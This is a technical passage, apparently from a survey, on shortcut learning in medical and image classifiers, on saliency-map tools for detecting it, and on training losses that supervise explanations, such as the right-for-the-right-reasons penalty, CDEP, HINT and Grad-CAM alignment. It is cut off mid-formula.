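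Most of the apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of scans were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan. About 91.5% of the positive scans came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the negative ones from NIH. Counting pairs from the same hospital as coin tosses, the rule's AUC is

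$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. Within each hospital, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as networks trained on that hospital's data alone.

Zech and colleagues used maps to look for the source of the signal that identified the hospital. A separate network, trained to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its maps divided each scan into 49 cells, and many cells contributed to the answer, so there was no single mark to erase. The researchers had to subtract the average to make particular features stand out, such as the labels that mark the left or right side of the body. Because the maps came from the hospital-naming network, they could show that the signal was available, but not that the pneumonia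 network used it.

Changing the training data gave better evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with equal numbers of scans from the two hospitals and pneumonia in 5% of scans overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well on the Indiana scans as on new scans from the training hospitals. When the rate was about ten times higher at one hospital, the network did better on scans from those hospitals but not on the Indiana scans.

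Of the four cases, this comes closest to a tested repair, but a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better performance at the new hospital. The network trained on the original, unbalanced data scored 0.815 on the Indiana scans, while the networks trained on one hospital's data scored 0.725 and 0.756. These differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 positive scans. Still, a network that uses a shortcut may perform better at a new hospital than the available alternatives if it has also learned from more data.

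*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a similar problem in COVID-19 detectors. Developers had often taken positive scans from one source and negative scans from another, so anything that identified the source also predicted the label. Saliency maps highlighted side labels and the edges of scans. DeGrave and colleagues also used generative networks to redraw scans to look more or less like positive ones. When they tested the detectors on scans from other hospitals, performance fell. Their main contribution was the diagnosis and a warning about how developers collect data. They also noted that good results at a new hospital do not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there.

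### A plant-disease model and its background

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski and colleagues used saliency maps to find and correct a fault in a network trained to recognise diseased sugar-beet leaves. The maps highlighted the background around the leaf tissue, which a plant scientist could tell was wrong because the symptoms are on the leaf. The researchers marked the background as irrelevant and retrained the network with a penalty on explanations that highlighted it, as Ross and colleagues had proposed. The new maps concentrated on the leaves.

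In explanatory interactive learning, a person inspects a model's explanations during training and corrects them. The correction can be a penalty on the explanation or new training data. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes how the person can create such data by copying the affected images and replacing the misleading feature with noise or another pattern, which breaks the link between the feature and the label.

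The plant photographs came from a single experimental setting, so even the held-out images had the same kind of background. Accuracy on those images cannot show whether the correction would help in another laboratory or in a field. The improved maps cannot show this either, because training directly penalised the old ones. Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated a model to produce almost arbitrary maps without changing its predictions. They conclude that adding an explanation penalty to the loss does not guarantee that the model will use different features.

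### Obstacles between a map and a repair

These cases illustrate five obstacles:

1. A map gives a place and not a property. The watermark had a place of its own. Scanner properties, which the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) lists among the shortcuts of medical models, do not, any more than texture or shape does.

2. A map covers one input at a time. Four out of five horse pictures had no watermark, and their maps could not have revealed it. Someone who inspects a few maps may also see a fault that hardly ever matters.

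3. Several causes can fit the same map. In ImageNet, Anders and colleagues found pictures of stoles (shawls) with rounded corners, but all of them showed the same person in the same blue stole. These pictures alone could not isolate the rounded corners as a feature.

4. A map names no training example or parameter to change. To trace the watermark to its source, Lapuschkin and colleagues had to search the dataset. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model, come closer to an instruction. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics study that used them to find harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

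5. The person who sees the map often cannot retrain the model. The developer, who can, may never see the scan.

### Tools that sort maps across a dataset

The second obstacle is the easiest to attack with software. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups. It shrinks each map, for instance to 20 by 20 values, and links it to the maps most similar to it. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The analysis uses a normalised form of

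$$L = D - W.$$

The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have some links, so one looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. A person still has to inspect the groups.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's horse maps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, watermarks in upright pictures and watermarks in wide ones. It also revealed a fault in the deep network that people had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square pictures, so the software filled the missing strips by copying pixels from the border. Pictures of aeroplanes often got plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them as evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most and sky blue lowered it least. A developer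 could easily change how the software fills the strips, but Lapuschkin and colleagues left that to future versions of the model.

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet's 1,000 classes by ranking the classes by how clearly their maps fall into groups. They found watermarks on pictures of cartons and garbage trucks, grey borders around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads above stoles. A high rank was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious feature, but a low rank did not rule one out. In a test with digits, the tool missed one network that often mistook coloured digits for the class with the colour. Distinct groups can also be harmless. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups were valid examples, and the suspicious one, bare upper bodies, came third out of 32.

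Hinns and Martens (2025) object in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that SpRAy compares maps by position. A watermark that moves around may end up in several groups, as it did with the upright and wide horse pictures. Their alternative, segment attribution tables, uses another program to outline named parts of each picture, such as eyes, mane or watermark. It then averages the attributions within each part, so the averages can be compared across pictures regardless of position.

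Hinns and Martens tested the tables on networks that distinguish horses from zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra training pictures had one. At 25%, accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points, though the gap later grew to 50. The tables thus gave an earlier warning than accuracy, but accuracy is a rather insensitive measure because it changes only when a prediction flips. Comparing the class scores with and without the watermark might also have given an early warning. Hinns and Martens put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves, so the experiment does not show that the tables would reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of. They leave using the tables to improve a model for future work.

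### Tools that link maps to changes in the model

Anders and colleagues found suspicious features and then removed their influence. One of their methods adds the feature to training images of all classes and continues training, so that the feature no longer predicts any one class. On the coloured digits, some of the original networks fell to about 10% accuracy when every test digit had the misleading colour. The corrected networks did almost as well on those digits as on ordinary test digits, where accuracy was about 99%.

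The results on ImageNet were mixed. Anders and colleagues compared each corrected network with one given the same extra training on unmodified images, testing both on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the suspicious feature pasted in. The correction clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons and with a jigsaw pattern, where the corrected network was about 50% accurate while the other network's accuracy collapsed. It helped only slightly with the mannequin heads. The correction did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

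For the garbage trucks, the correction consistently reduced the attribution on the watermark but hardly changed accuracy. Pasting in the watermark had done little harm to either network in the first place. A developer who judged the correction by the maps would have counted it as a success.

Their second method needs no retraining. It represents the feature as a direction $v$ of length one in the network's internal values $a$, found by comparing images with and without the feature. If $z$ is the average of these values for clean images, the method replaces $a$ with

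$$h(a) = (I - vv^T)a + vv^T z.$$

This sets the part of $a$ along $v$ to its clean average and leaves the rest unchanged. When Anders and colleagues added the mannequin-head direction to the internal values at one layer, the average normalised score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the correction restored it to 0.87. But this test adds and removes the same direction, so it would succeed even if the direction represented something other than mannequin heads. They therefore went back to the maps to check what the direction represented. With the rounded corners, the correction removed the corners' influence at one layer, but at a later layer it mainly reduced the attribution on the blue stole.

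Labarta and colleagues asked eight experts to correct two faults by turning internal components up or down. The first fault was that a written word overrode the object in the picture, and the second was a gender bias in recognising occupations. All eight experts corrected both. One of them fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without having recognised it or found the responsible component, so a corrected prediction is weak evidence that the user understood the cause. Labarta and colleagues chose known faults with visible signs and warn against expecting the same success with subtler ones. One of the experts wanted results on a full test set before trusting the method.

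### How far people use interpretability findings

Orgad and colleagues attribute the shortage of practical results to incentives, methods and deployment. Researchers can publish a new explanation method without showing any use for it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Many studies use small models or simplified tasks and do not compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. In AxBench, a benchmark that does make this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. Even useful methods may require specialist knowledge or access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private.

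At a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, 21.8% of submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This figure depends on reviewers' judgement, and the share could well be higher in the field as a whole, since these papers were submitted to a workshop on this very subject. A citation study by Mosbach and colleagues (2024) found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their concepts, and that most citations do not credit the papers with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Citations would miss repairs that companies make without publishing them, and neither finding is specific to saliency maps.

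Some researchers reject the demand for immediate usefulness. David Bau argued in 2025 for research driven by curiosity, because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful action. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary and give an example from language models. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers as a kind of memory that links patterns to stored content. The description did not imply any particular action, but it helped inspire later methods for editing what a model has stored. This is a good reason to fund and publish work without an obvious application, but a weaker defence of a saliency method that its developers offer as a debugging tool, because others can test that claim.

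## Training objectives that supervise explanations

Explanation-guided learning computes an explanation during training and adds a term to the loss that grows as the explanation differs more from an annotation. The methods differ mainly in which explanation they compute and how they compare it with the annotation. Some use the annotation to alter the input instead.

### The general form

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the loss as

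$$L(\theta) = L_{task}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \, d\big(E_\theta(x), E^*\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss for a network $f$ with weights $\theta$. In the second, $E_\theta(x)$ is the explanation that a saliency method computes for input $x$, $E^*$ is the explanation a person has specified, and $d$ is the distance between them. $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts relative to the label. In one of their examples, about half of the photographs of harmless skin lesions show a coloured patch, and none of the photographs of cancerous lesions do. Here $E_\theta(x)$ is the importance of the patch, and $E^*$ is zero.

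Many saliency methods and distances fit this form, provided they are differentiable. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) applies it to a network that locates crack tips. The target explanation comes from theory, and the second term uses the cosine similarity of the two explanations, which compares their patterns and ignores their overall magnitude.

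Supervising explanations works only if the explanation is faithful and the annotation is correct. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels would.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient as the explanation. With $n$ for the training examples, $d$ for the features and $k$ for the classes, their loss is

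$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad s_n = \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}.$$

The first term is the log-loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The last term penalizes large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting.

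The middle term is the input-gradient penalty. The annotation mask $A$ contains a 1 wherever feature $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$, and a 0 elsewhere. For each marked feature, the term squares the derivative of $s_n$, the summed log-probabilities of all classes, with respect to that feature, so positive and negative influences count equally. An unannotated example has a row of zeros and adds nothing to the penalty, so a team can annotate only part of its data. A mask of all ones shrinks every input gradient. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that shrinking input gradients can by itself improve performance on new data, so an input-gradient penalty may help for reasons unrelated to what the mask marks.

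The mask has a separate row for each example, so it can mark a hospital's token wherever it appears in each scan. The penalty discourages the model from using the marked features but leaves them in the input. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting the features because human annotations may be imprecise.

They could instead have increased the gradients of relevant features, but they decided against it because even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient. Far from the boundary between two classes, a slight change in the input does not affect a good model's answer. Nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be, either, whereas the target for irrelevant ones is zero. The drawback is that the loss discourages the network from using the token but does not direct it to the lung, so the network may rely on another shortcut that nobody marked. But Friedrich,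 Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, point out that rewarding relevant features does not ensure that the network ignores the shortcut.

Training with this loss requires second derivatives. The penalty contains gradients with respect to the inputs, so differentiating it with respect to the network's weights means going back through the gradient computation itself. According to Rieger and colleagues, even the simplest methods of this kind more than double the memory needed. On a small network for handwritten digits, Friedrich and colleagues measured a training time of 492 seconds, compared with 96 for ordinary training.

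Researchers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, because a model that uses the shortcut will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference in their test, but a far larger value reduced the model to guessing.

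### The penalty in a two-class model

A logistic model with two features shows what the penalty measures. Let the score be $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, let $p$ be the resulting probability of the first class, and let the mask mark $x_2$ as irrelevant. The derivatives of the two log-probabilities are

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_2} = (1-p)\,w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial \log (1-p)}{\partial x_2} = -p\,w_2,$$

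and their sum is $(1-2p)\,w_2$. With $p = 0.9$ and $w_2 = 2$ the sum is −1.6, so the squared penalty is 2.56. With $p = 0.5$ the penalty is zero whatever the weight. A model may therefore rely heavily on the irrelevant feature and incur no penalty on an example where other evidence happens to cancel it. The same happens with more classes whenever the network gives all of them equal probability. This gap should matter little if the network is confident on most training examples, as it tends to be when a shortcut predicts the label well.

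Other derivatives would give quite different penalties. For $w_2 = 2$ and an example of the first class, the squared values are:

| Quantity differentiated | Derivative with respect to $x_2$ | Squared, $p = 0.5$ | Squared, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | $(1-2p)\,w_2$ | 0 | 2.56 |
| Probability of the first class | $p(1-p)\,w_2$ | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Log-loss | $-(1-p)\,w_2$ | 1.00 | 0.04 |
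| Class score $f$ | $w_2$ | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best. This may be because a penalty on the gradient of the probability itself nearly vanishes once the model is confident, as the table shows. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) restates the 2017 penalty with the gradient of the log-loss instead. That version barely penalizes a model for using a shortcut when its prediction is confident and correct.

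The example also shows the effect of the second derivatives. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, again with $p = 0.9$ and $w_2 = 2$, the derivative of the squared penalty is 3.71 with respect to $w_2$ and 1.15 with respect to $w_1$. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore lowers both weights. It lowers $w_1$, the weight of the relevant feature, because a less confident prediction also reduces the penalty. The log-loss pushes the weights in the opposite direction, and $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between the two terms.

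### Finding another explanation without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows which features are irrelevant. For this case, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call "find another explanation", which builds the masks from the models themselves:

1. Train a model without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training set, and mark every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one for that example.
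3. Train a new model with the marked features penalised.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat.

They often set $c$ to 0.67, which tended to mark 2 to 5% of the features. The procedure ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then examines the models and chooses the one with the best explanations. The number of accurate models roughly indicates how much redundant information the data contain, and the examples on which the models disagree are good candidates for closer review.

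In the earlier pneumonia example, the model has a weight of 2.20 on the hospital's token and 1.39 on the lung sign. The lung sign's gradient is 63% of the token's, just under the threshold, so the first mask contains only the token. With a strong enough penalty, the second model relies on the lung sign alone. The third is penalised for using either feature, so it can only guess. The expert would compare the first two models, which are 90% and 80% accurate on scans from the old hospital, and would have to recognise that the less accurate one is better.

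The result depends on the threshold. If the lung sign agreed with the label in 85% of scans instead of 80%, its weight would be 1.73, or 79% of the token's weight. The first mask would then include both features, and the procedure would never produce the model that uses only the lung sign.

### Other measures of a feature's contribution

GradMask, from Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, stays close to the 2017 penalty. It is meant for small sets of medical images in which experts have outlined the lesions. With $M$ equal to 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside, and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ for the outputs for "unhealthy" and "healthy", the main version adds

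$$\Big\lVert \frac{\partial\, |\hat y_1 - \hat y_0|}{\partial x} \cdot (1 - M) \Big\rVert_2$$

to the loss for each image. Simpson and colleagues use the difference between the outputs because a change in the image that raises both equally does not help the network tell the classes apart. If the outputs are class scores, the derivative in the logistic example is $w_2$ or $-w_2$ at any level of confidence, so the penalty does not fade near $p = 0.5$. The mask also involves a bolder claim. Ross and colleagues' mask can mark one known artefact, but $1 - M$ declares everything outside the lesion irrelevant, including nearby tissue that might help with the diagnosis.

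Another successor, which Friedrich and colleagues call RBR, multiplies the input gradient by an influence function, which estimates how changing a training example would change the model. RBR took 1,009 seconds in their timing test, longer than any other method they compared.

Rieger and colleagues replace the gradient altogether. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the class scores $g(x)$ into two parts,

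$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x),$$

where $\beta_S$ is the contribution of a chosen group of features $S$ and $\gamma_S$ is everything else. The split starts at the input and continues layer by layer to the output. After converting the scores to a probability scale, the method penalises the absolute difference between $\beta_S$ and a target value:

$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{S} \big\lVert \beta_S(x_i) - E^*_{i,S} \big\rVert_1 .$$

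In the logistic example, $x_2$ contributes $w_2x_2$ to the linear score. Unlike the gradient, this contribution is zero when $x_2$ is zero.

Working with groups allows annotations that do not refer to specific locations. To stop a network from recognising digits by their colour, Rieger and colleagues set the target importance of each individual pixel to zero. One pixel is enough to reveal the colour, but shape depends on several pixels together, so the network has to use combinations of pixels. This constraint cannot be written as a mask of irrelevant regions. Annotations can also come from simple rules. For the skin photographs, software found the patches by their unusual colour.

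CDEP computes the decomposition in the same forward pass as the prediction, so it avoids second derivatives and needs little extra memory. It also lets developers freeze a network's early layers and retrain only the last ones. How much time this saves is disputed. Rieger and colleagues reported that CDEP was much faster than Erion and colleagues' method. Erion and colleagues attribute that result to errors in the reimplementation and say their method is often faster. In Friedrich and colleagues' test, CDEP took 451 seconds and the input-gradient penalty took 492, but the network was small, so memory was unlikely to be a problem.

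Erion and colleagues object to plain gradients for a different reason: a penalty on them has no effect where the network's output has levelled off. Integrated gradients avoid this, but typically take 20 to 300 gradient computations per input. Erion and colleagues' alternative, expected gradients, averages over baselines $x'$ drawn from the training data $D$:

$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

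Here $\alpha$ is a random position on the line between the baseline and the input. The earlier one-variable function has zero gradient at an input of 2. If half of the training data lie at 0 and half at 2, its expected gradient at 2 is 0.5, because the baselines at 0 contribute 1 on average and those at 2 contribute nothing.

During training, Erion and colleagues estimate the average from as little as one random baseline and position per example, which adds one gradient computation per step. Single estimates are noisy, but the noise partly averages out over many steps. If the penalty squares the attributions, some bias remains, because the square of a noisy estimate is larger on average than the square of the true value.

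### Ranking the regions of an image

A visual question answering network can often answer a question such as "What color are the bananas?" correctly from the question alone, by saying "yellow" without using the photograph. Penalising irrelevant image regions would do little to prevent this, so in *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) try to make the network more sensitive to the regions that people use to answer the question.

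Their annotations come from an experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. An object detector divides the picture into regions. If $E_{in}$ is the average human attention inside region $r$ and $E_{out}$ the average outside it, the region's human importance is

$$s_r = \frac{E_{in}}{E_{in} + E_{out}}.$$

The network represents each region by a list of numbers $P^r_i$, and its importance to the network is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score $o$:

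$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}.$$

Human importance lies between 0 and 1, but network importance has no fixed range, so the method, human importance-aware network tuning (HINT), compares only the order of the regions. It finds the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order and minimises

$$\sum_{(r',r)\in \mathcal{S}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{task}.$$

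Suppose people rank a bat above a ball and the ball above the crowd, and the network's values for them are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the bat and the ball are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss is 0.3. Training could lower the loss by raising the bat's value above the ball's, but it could also do so by shrinking all the values towards zero, which would make the network less sensitive to the picture. Only the task loss, which has a weight of 10 here, counteracts this shrinking.

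Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking loss to the network's attention weights, and found that this did not reduce its reliance on common answers. Attention weights determine which regions the later layers receive information from, but those layers may not use it. The gradient of the answer depends on all the layers between the regions and the answer, so a loss on the gradient can change all of them.

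Friedrich and colleagues' comparison includes a method labelled HINT, but that version replaces the original's ranking loss with the squared difference between a Grad-CAM map and the mask, so its results are weak evidence about the original.

*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) describes a problem with training only on the correct answer's explanation. Shown a man eating a banana and asked what he is eating, a network may answer "hot dog", which is common in the training data. The banana in the picture strongly influences both answers, so the explanation for "banana" looks right and HINT has nothing to correct.

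Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), has two parts. It begins with a set $I$ of regions that probably contains the important one. With $S(a, v)$ for the sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $v$, and $a^*$ for the correct answer, the first loss is

$$L_{infl} = \min_{i \in I} \sum_{j \notin I} \max\big(S(a^*, v_j) - S(a^*, v_i),\, 0\big).$$

The loss is zero when at least one region in the set influences the correct answer as much as or more than every region outside the set. This requires less information than a full human ranking of regions, so the set can come from rougher sources, such as the nouns in a written explanation or in the question and answer.

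The second loss applies when wrong answers score higher than the correct one. If $v^*$ is the most influential region in the set and $B$ contains up to five such wrong answers, it is

$$L_{crit} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a^*, v^*)\big).$$

This lowers the banana's influence on "hot dog" relative to its influence on "banana". The factor $w(a)$ is small for wrong answers close in meaning to the right one, so answering "cattle" instead of "cow" adds little to the loss.

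### Aligning Grad-CAM maps with a mask

A Grad-CAM map is convenient to compare with a rough outline or box because it belongs to one class and has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. The network for sugar-beet leaves used a penalty of this kind. In Friedrich and colleagues' formulation, the penalty multiplies the normalised map by a mask of the irrelevant region and squares the result. Because Grad-CAM discards evidence against a class, any such penalty ignores that evidence too. It may therefore fail to detect when a network treats a missing token as evidence for "healthy".

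Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, had introduced a related method, the guided attention inference network. Classifiers often highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, and Li and colleagues wanted maps that cover all of it. They use the map $H$ to erase the highlighted part of the image $I$:

$$I^* = I - T(H) \odot I,$$

where $T$ is close to 1 where the map is above a threshold and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The "attention mining" loss is the score of the correct class on the erased image $I^*$. If the network still recognises a boat there, the map has missed part of what it uses, and training extends the map.

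This step needs no annotations, but it might extend the map to the water as readily as to the rest of the boat. When masks are available, Li and colleagues add the squared difference between the map and the mask $M$:

$$L = L_{class} + L_{mining} + 10\,(H - M)^2 .$$

In their experiments on outlining objects, only 1 to 10% of the labels were such masks.

Two recent methods disagree on whether the map should fill the mask. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, argue that suppressing attention outside the object is not enough. (They use "attention" for the Grad-CAM map, not for attention weights.) With $\bar H_{in}$ and $\bar H_{out}$ for the map's average values inside and outside the mask, they add

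$$\lambda\,(\bar H_{out} - \bar H_{in})$$

to the loss, which rewards high values inside as well as low values outside. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, work with boxes that radiologists have drawn around findings on chest X-rays. A box also contains normal tissue, and requiring the map to fill it would teach the network to use that tissue. They set values below half of the map's maximum to zero, call the result $G$, and penalise only the share of it outside the box:

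$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} G_{ij}} .$$

Suppose the mask covers 20 cells. One map has a value of 1 in a single cell inside the mask, another has a value of 1 in all 20, and both are zero elsewhere. Faruqui and Dubey's penalty is zero for both maps. Hundal and colleagues' term, before weighting, is −0.05 for the first map and −1 for the second, so minimizing it favors the second. Li and colleagues' summed squared difference is 19 for the first and 0 for the second. Filling the mask makes sense when the mask exactly outlines an object that is relevant throughout. It makes less sense when the mask is a box around a small lesion, or when one part of the object is enough to identify it.

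A chest X-ray can show several findings at once. Faruqui and Dubey compute a separate map for each finding and compare it only with that finding's bounding boxes, so a map for an enlarged heart gets no credit for highlighting a lung nodule. They average the penalties within each finding and then across findings, so that common findings don't dominate the average.

Both papers also reduce the computation required. Computing a Grad-CAM map normally takes one backward pass per image. Hundal and colleagues add up the class scores of all images in a batch and do a single backward pass from the sum. This gives the same maps as long as the network processes each image independently, because the derivative of one image's score with respect to another image's feature maps is then zero.

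Faruqui and Dubey avoid second derivatives in their transformers by treating Grad-CAM's channel weights, the averaged gradients in the map, as constants. The explanation loss can then change the features the network computes, but it cannot directly change how strongly the class score depends on them. They keep the full computation for their convolutional network, so the same loss formula can produce different training updates in the two kinds of model.

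### Training without annotations

A loss can also favour explanations with a general property instead of matching a target for each image. Erion and colleagues call any differentiable penalty on attributions an attribution prior, because it expresses a belief about what the attributions should look like before the network has seen the data. For images, they penalise differences between the attributions $\phi$ of neighbouring pixels:

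$$\Omega = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}| .$$

For data on gene activity, they use a network of known interactions, where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$ and $\bar\phi_i$ is a gene's average absolute attribution:

$$\Omega = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2 .$$

A third prior favours a few large attributions over many small ones, for medical records with little training data.

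The gene prior improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. A randomly rearranged gene network gave no improvement over training without a prior, so the biological knowledge seems to have mattered. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not help significantly either. The image prior made a photograph classifier more robust to noise but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. None of these priors identifies a shortcut, so a smooth map can still highlight a whole meadow.

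Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, want cleaner gradients. At each step, their method finds the $k$ features with the lowest gradients and replaces them, in images with random values. It then runs the network on both the original input $x$ and the altered input $\tilde x$ and minimises

$$L_{task} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\Vert\, f_\theta(\tilde x)\big).$$

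The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two sets of predicted probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. Minimising it trains the network to give the same answer without the features it already used least. In a test on small photographs, one pass through the training data took 75 seconds instead of 24. *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (Lavaei, Beigzad and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant that replaces features below an adjustable threshold and also penalises the total size of the gradients.

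The method could make a model rely more on a shortcut. In the two-feature model of pneumonia scans, the lung sign has the smaller gradient. If the method replaces one feature per scan, it will replace the lung sign and train the model to predict without it. Ismail and colleagues present the procedure as a way to get more faithful saliency maps, not as a way to fix shortcuts.

### Constraining explanations and altering inputs

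The input-gradient penalties, CDEP, the ranking losses and the Grad-CAM penalties all constrain the explanation. The network receives the whole image, and the loss depends on what a saliency method computes from it. Other methods use a mask to cover or replace part of the image, and the loss depends on how the network responds to the altered image. One method in Friedrich and colleagues' typology adds copies of the training images with the irrelevant region randomised. ActDiff, from *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), penalises differences between the network's internal values for an image and for a copy with the background shuffled. Attention mining and saliency-guided training also alter the input, but they use the network's own map instead of an annotation to decide what to change.

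If the saliency method is inaccurate, the network may satisfy a constraint on the explanation while still relying on the shortcut. Training on altered inputs doesn't depend on the saliency method, because the loss measures the network's behaviour. But someone must choose what replaces the missing region, and the network learns only about the replacements it has seen. An altered image may also look unlike any real one, which is a weakness of occlusion maps too.

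Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, combine both approaches for visual question answering. Let $e$ mark the regions that people consider relevant and $u$ the remaining ones. $x_e$ and $x_u$ are versions of the input that keep only those regions, $\tilde e$ is the network's explanation, and $\tilde e_u$ is its part over the irrelevant regions. The objectives, which they add to the task loss with separate weights, are:

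| Objective | Loss term | What the mask does |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\text{CrossEnt}(f(x_e),\, y)$ | Alters the input: only relevant regions remain |
| Uncertainty | $D_{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\Vert\, f(x_u))$ | Alters the input: only irrelevant regions remain |
| Invariance | $\lVert \tilde e_u \rVert_1$ | Constrains the explanation: irrelevant regions should have no attribution |
| Alignment | $-\cos(e,\, \tilde e)$ | Constrains the explanation: the whole pattern should match the annotation |

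For the question about the bananas, the sufficiency term trains the network to answer correctly when only the bananas remain. The uncertainty term trains it to assign equal probability to every answer when the bananas are missing, which discourages it from answering "yellow" by default. Earlier work by Chang and colleagues had trained networks to choose any class except the true one when the relevant region was missing. Ying and colleagues remove a region by replacing every number that represents it with −1, which worked best among the replacements they tried.

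The two terms that constrain the explanation have different effects. If people marked two regions as relevant and the network's explanation contains only one, the invariance penalty is zero, but the cosine similarity is 0.71 instead of 1. The alignment term therefore pushes the network to use both regions, even if one would be enough.

Ying and colleagues also tried altering the input, training the network to give the same answer with and without some of the irrelevant regions, but penalising the explanation worked better. Of the explanations they supervised, the plain gradient worked best, ahead of expected gradients and several methods that remove regions one at a time or in combination. This conflicts with Erion and colleagues' results on genes and photographs, so the better choice may depend on the task. Ying and colleagues report that random annotations did not produce the same gain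 in accuracy, a check that some earlier methods for this task had failed.

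## What theory says an explanation penalty can guarantee

An input-gradient penalty controls how steeply the output responds to a marked feature at the training examples. To repair a shortcut, the output must also stay the same when the feature takes a quite different value, as when a hospital's token disappears from a scan. Let $x$ be the token's visibility, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose that a model's output depends on it through

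$$g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3, \qquad g'(x) = 6x(1-x).$$

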